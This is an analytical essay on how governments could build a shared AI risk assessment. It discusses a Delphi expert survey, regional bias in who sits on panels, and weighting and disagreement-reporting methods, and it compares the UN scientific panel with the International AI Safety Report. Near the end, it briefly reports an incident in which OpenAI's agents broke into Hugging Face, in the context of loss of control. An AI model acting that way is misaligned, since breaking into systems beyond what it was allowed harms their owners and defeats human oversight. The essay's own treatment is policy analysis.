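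Poorer states also have reason to doubt that they will receive what they are promised in return for following the rules. After the US order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, a promise of access to an American service is worth less to them than chips in Kigali or engineers who have finished their training. Donors would prefer to offer access, because they can cancel it if a government breaks the rules. A workable agreement might release chips in stages as a country builds its testing institute, with an independent body deciding whether each side has met its commitments.

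Chinese companies already release capable models free of charge and without safety duties, so governments that can download them have less reason to accept US or EU conditions in exchange for access to AI. A Western offer of mainly model access would probably fail, but one that pays for data centres, electricity and training could compete, because these governments still need compute and skilled people.

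## How a shared risk assessment could be built

Governments can reach an agreement on AI while disagreeing about its dangers, but they still have to decide which dangers to test for and what to fund first. A *shared risk assessment* would help them decide. It is a joint statement, accepted by experts from many countries, of how likely and how severe AI harms are. Its organisers have to choose a panel, define the harms, collect estimates, combine them and report where the panel disagrees. Regional differences can distort the result at each step.

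*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing so far to a shared risk assessment. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, and shows both what such a study can achieve and how easily it can leave out most of the world.

### What the Delphi study found

The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

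"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide or of infrastructure across a continent. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
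| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The intervals overlap so much that the order within the top five is not very informative.

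Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. The experts considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing the risks.

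There are reasons to think these alarming estimates are too high. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would imply an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the catastrophes are probably correlated. An expert could have been thinking of either a million deaths or worldwide losses of $100 billion, which is a far lower threshold. In forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. People who specialise in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and some of these specialists had nominated themselves.

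Each of the 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists, so even this mostly Western panel did not share a set of priorities.

### Choosing the panel

The study's region table covers 211 people. Of these, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe, 17 in Asia, 15 in Oceania, six in the Middle East, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. One was listed as "other". The table does not separate China from India.

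The true African number may be slightly higher, because 61 participants are missing from the table, but a few more people would not change the balance. The paper's co-authors include Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria and an employee of the African telecoms company MTN, and its acknowledgements include Samuel Segun, who led the paper on an African agenda for AI safety. Tsinghua University and Concordia AI also supplied participants.

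Saeri and colleagues tried to recruit a diverse panel, but their methods made this harder. They invited people they had found through conferences, publications and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues, but a researcher in Boston mostly knows people who attend the same conferences. Volunteers could also join, but they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk, and few African countries have many such jobs.

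Organisers could relax the second rule without lowering their standards. Someone who has spent ten years investigating mobile money fraud in Nairobi knows more about how AI scams will work there than most people who publish on AI safety. The panel would need such people to assess local harms and machine-learning researchers to assess what models can do.

### Defining the harms

The 24 categories came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. None of them specifically covers the risk that a foreign government or company cuts off a country's access to AI. "Power centralisation" comes closest, but an expert could rate it without thinking about access. Chinese standards officials and African researchers both treat dependence on foreign suppliers as a safety problem, and such a cutoff happened in June 2026 with the US order to Anthropic.

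Some definitions are also politically contested. The severity scale lists a "total surveillance state" as catastrophic and has a separate column for democratic norms. One anonymous participant cited the treatment of Uyghurs and of Palestinians as examples of discriminatory AI already doing severe harm. Many experts would accept these examples, but the Chinese and Israeli governments would not sign a document that included them.

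A fixed dollar threshold undercounts harm in poor countries. The $100 billion threshold for a financial catastrophe is about 0.3 per cent of what the American economy produces in a year. Rwanda produces roughly $14 billion, so an AI failure could wipe out a year of its output without counting as a catastrophe. The loss would not count as "severe" either, because that category ends at $10 billion. The threshold of a million deaths has the same problem, since Cabo Verde could lose its entire population of about half a million without reaching it.

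Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because cybercrime and some other risks already cost the world more than that each year. The change was sensible for a global scale, but it moved disasters in poor countries further from the top category.

The obvious correction is to divide the loss by national income:

relative loss = financial loss ÷ annual national output

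A $7 billion loss equals 50 per cent of GDP in Rwanda and about 0.02 per cent in the United States, a difference that the absolute figure does not show. But ranking losses only by their share of GDP could place a bad year in a country of 10,000 people above a disaster that ruins millions in a large one. An assessment should therefore report both the absolute and the relative loss.

### Collecting the estimates

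Experts can give different answers because they have different policies in mind. "Existing practices" include the AI Act for someone in Brussels, compulsory registration of chatbots for someone in Beijing and very little for someone in a country with no AI law. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" brief, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A shared assessment could instead name the measures, such as independent testing before release and compulsory incident reports, and ask how much each would help. Translation and habits in answering survey questions also add noise.

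Beliefs about timing get mixed in as well. Suppose, to take an invented case, that an expert in San Francisco gives a dangerous ability an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and an expert in Bengaluru gives it 20 per cent. Both think that if it arrives, there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by that date. Their answers to a single combined question would be

San Francisco: 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent

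Bengaluru: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent

The Indian expert seems a quarter as worried, although the two agree completely about how dangerous the ability is. Asking about arrival and harm separately would show this agreement, and the organisers could update the arrival estimate as AI improves without repeating the whole survey.

The Delphi method can also sideline the views of regions with few participants. Between rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments and, for at least some questions, an AI-generated summary of those comments. If two Africans see a chart made up almost entirely of North American and European answers, they may drift towards that majority even if its arguments are weak. A summary of 100 comments might also easily leave out the only one from Dakar. Organisers can guard against both problems by publishing the first-round answers by region and showing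 each region's reasons separately.

### Combining them

The simplest way to combine regional estimates is a linear pool, the weighted average that AI Impacts also uses for its surveys:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵣ is the average probability given by experts in region r, wᵣ is that region's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Saeri and colleagues averaged across individuals, so each region's weight was its share of the panel.

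This example uses the real panel but invented probabilities. African experts put a risk at 40 per cent and everyone else puts it at 20.

| Weights | Africa's weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one share | 2 ÷ 211, or 0.9% | 20.2% |
| Equal for the seven named regions | 1 ÷ 7, or 14.3% | 22.9% |
| By population | about 18% | 23.6% |

With the present weights, experts from one continent can double their estimate and move the world figure by only a fifth of a percentage point, compared with almost three points under equal weights. The difference can matter when readers pay attention to a cut-off such as 10 per cent. If African experts said 30 per cent and everyone else said 9, the pooled estimate would be 9.2 per cent with the present weights and 12 per cent with equal ones.

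Reweighting does not solve the problem, however, because Africa's 40 per cent comes from two people. With equal regional weights, each of them counts about 45 times as much as a North American. If one said 40 per cent and the other changed their answer from 0 to 80, the world estimate would rise from 20.0 to 25.7 per cent. Such an estimate would reflect which two Africans responded more than it reflected African expert opinion.

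Weighting the regions equally makes the whole panel's estimates less precise. If experts disagree with one another to the same extent in every region, the 210 people in the seven named regions become about as informative as a balanced panel of 43. The actual loss is greater because participants rated only the risks they knew, about eight of the 24 on average. Many of the risks may have had no African estimate to reweight.

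Recruitment therefore has to come first. If individual answers within a region typically differ from the regional average by 20 percentage points, the standard error of that average is

20 ÷ √n

It is about 14 points with two experts and under 3 with 50. Fifty experts in each of seven regions would make a panel of 350, not much bigger than the one Saeri and colleagues assembled.

Equal weights for regions are also hard to justify in principle. Oceania would count as much as Asia, which has about 100 times as many people and includes both China and India. For some questions, an expert's region should not matter. Virologists and AI testers, wherever they live, should judge whether a model can help someone design a virus. But estimating how many people in Lagos would lose their savings to scams that use cloned voices takes knowledge of Lagos.

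### From one number to a map

A shared assessment can best use both technical and regional knowledge by dividing each risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster specialists do, and judging vulnerability by a society's capacity to respond. Technical experts from all regions can estimate the hazard together, while each region's own experts estimate its exposure and vulnerability.

In a hypothetical dispute about cloned-voice fraud, an expert in Copenhagen expects 2 per cent of adults in Denmark to lose money to it by 2030, and one in Accra expects 24 per cent of adults in Ghana to do so.

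| | Denmark | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: chance that criminals get a cheap tool that works in local languages | 80% | 80% |
| Exposure: share of adults they then reach | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those adults whom nobody protects or refunds | 5% | 50% |
| Expected share of adults who lose money | 2% | 24% |

The two experts agree about the technology and nearly agree about how many people criminals will reach. The twelvefold gap between their estimates comes almost entirely from differences in banking and refunds. Both can therefore accept the same risk assessment, even though they seemed to disagree about whether AI fraud is serious, and the assessment suggests where money would help. If they had given different figures for the hazard, they would have disagreed about the technology itself, and a test of voice-cloning tools in Twi might have settled the question.

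Real data show the same kind of variation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Danish data. It takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The panel also considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer means to recover.

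Saeri and colleagues asked about vulnerability for seven kinds of actor and 14 industries, and much of their method could be extended to countries. Governments may dislike the results, since a low capacity score would be a public judgement on their courts, banks or police. The approach also adds little to assessing the risk of extinction, because no country has the capacity to repair that harm.

### Reporting disagreement

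A pooled figure should always appear with the range of opinion behind it. Saeri and colleagues published the full distributions of severity ratings and did not declare a consensus on them. For vulnerability and responsibility, they declared a consensus when at least 90 per cent of ratings were within one point of the median and enough fell exactly on it (over 60 per cent in the main text, over 50 in the supplement). The 17 Asian and two African experts make up 9 per cent of the people in the region table, so the study would still have recorded a consensus if all of them had dissented from a rating that everyone else shared.

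A better rule would require agreement within each region as well as across the whole panel. The organisers could also report how much of the disagreement is regional, using a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within regions + variance between regional averages

In the invented example with Africa at 40 per cent and the other six regions at 20, equal weights give a variance between regions of about 49. If individual answers within each region have a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance within regions is 400, and regional differences account for about 11 per cent of the total variance. Readers would then know that African experts were more worried on average, but that most of the disagreement was between experts in the same region.

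A shared risk assessment could record why experts disagree as well as how much. Saeri and colleagues think disputes over who is vulnerable are largely about facts and could be resolved with better evidence, while disputes over who is responsible are largely about values. Labelling each dispute as mainly about facts or mainly about values would keep negotiators from commissioning more research on questions it can't answer.

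In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) recommend presenting competing positions with the evidence for each, and using fixed terms for confidence. An entry might then read, "Likely (60 to 80 per cent), medium confidence. Four members from West Africa put the probability higher, because few local banks refund victims of fraud." Because the entry gives the reason for the higher estimate, a finance minister in Abuja could use it, and one in Berlin could see why it might not apply there.

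### Two standing bodies

A survey is a snapshot, and this one ended before the incidents of 2026. Two permanent efforts could keep an assessment up to date.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Choice of members | Governments nominate advisers; a chair leads the writers | Open call, Secretary-General's list, Assembly vote |
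| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Published by early December 2026 | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, thematic brief in September 2026 |
| Treatment of dissent | Principles call for explaining where and why experts disagree | July report presents a "broad consensus" |
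| Governments outside | US not listed among nominators in 2026; most of Africa never invited | US and Paraguay voted against the appointments |

According to the UK government, the Safety Report has an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries are those the UK invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit, so one government's choices still determine which countries advise. That is why Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries on the panel.

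The UN panel is much more balanced. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and no nationality may have more than two of the 40 seats. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Eight members are listed under African countries, two under China, one under India and 15 under Western countries. Under a UN draft resolution (2025), one co-chair would come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

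As in surveys of researchers, counting by nationality can mislead because people may work in another country. Aleksandra Korolova, listed under Latvia, works at Princeton. The two bodies also share some people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran has advised it on India's behalf and sits on the UN panel. This overlap makes it easier to keep the two assessments consistent, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups.

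The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, so even a panel with balanced membership has less research from other places to draw on. An Ethiopian member can point out that a finding from Ohio may not hold in Addis Ababa, but may have no Ethiopian study to cite.

The Safety Report has clearer rules on dissent than the UN panel. The UK government said the 2024 interim version highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The UN panel also has a mandate to document disagreement, but its July report says only that members broadly agree and that none is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues call this a smoothed consensus. They also ask why the report gives catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests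 of some prominent members. Without a published method, readers can't tell whether the panel weighed these risks against each other or adopted the emphasis from its members' research. In February, Britain had urged members to publish how they would handle differences of opinion.

The panel's September brief is more careful about what is known. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release on the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The brief separates what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from what might happen with more capable agents, and it doesn't predict a severe loss of control. A common definition is progress, given how differently Chinese, African and Western documents have used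 the term. A panel with members from every region was also willing to publish a warning about this risk, though the brief doesn't show how many of its African or Chinese members are as concerned as Bengio.

The American government is the most important one not taking part. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach". Two American scientists serve on it in a personal capacity, but most frontier laboratories are American, and neither body can compel them to share test results. China voted with the developing countries and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

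### What climate assessment suggests

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In climate assessment, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Because every state has a formal say, it is harder for any of them to dismiss the result as other countries' science.

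An AI assessment modeled on the climate one would be slow and open to political pressure. A climate assessment takes six to seven years. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubled every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years, so an AI assessment on that schedule would be long out of date when it was published. Governments also approve the climate summary line by line. If they did the same for AI, they would almost certainly remove the Delphi participant's sentence about Uyghurs and Palestinians.

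Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating the AI panel's experts and a way to guide its administration, while rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides had a point, since a ministry may nominate a loyal official instead of its best scientist, but a selection run entirely by experts tends to favour people other experts already know. The UN eventually exempted the panel's findings from official review and left the members to write their own rules.

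A body that is independent of governments can still depend on companies or donors. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Tucker and colleagues list the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and a fund connected with the technology industry. They want each member's interests published individually.

A compromise would let governments propose questions and comment publicly on drafts, while the scientists decide the final text. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested something similar, with a council of 40 states and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. But with so few experts, some regions might have had only one or none.

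The UN panel could also fill the gap in the Delphi study. Its rules allow it to form working groups and consult outside experts, and it already has the names of 2,600 people who wanted to take part. If only one in 20 of them were African, there would still be 130 candidates for a regional panel of 50. The UN panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Saeri and colleagues completed three Delphi rounds in three months, so the first regional estimates could be ready by then if recruitment began soon.
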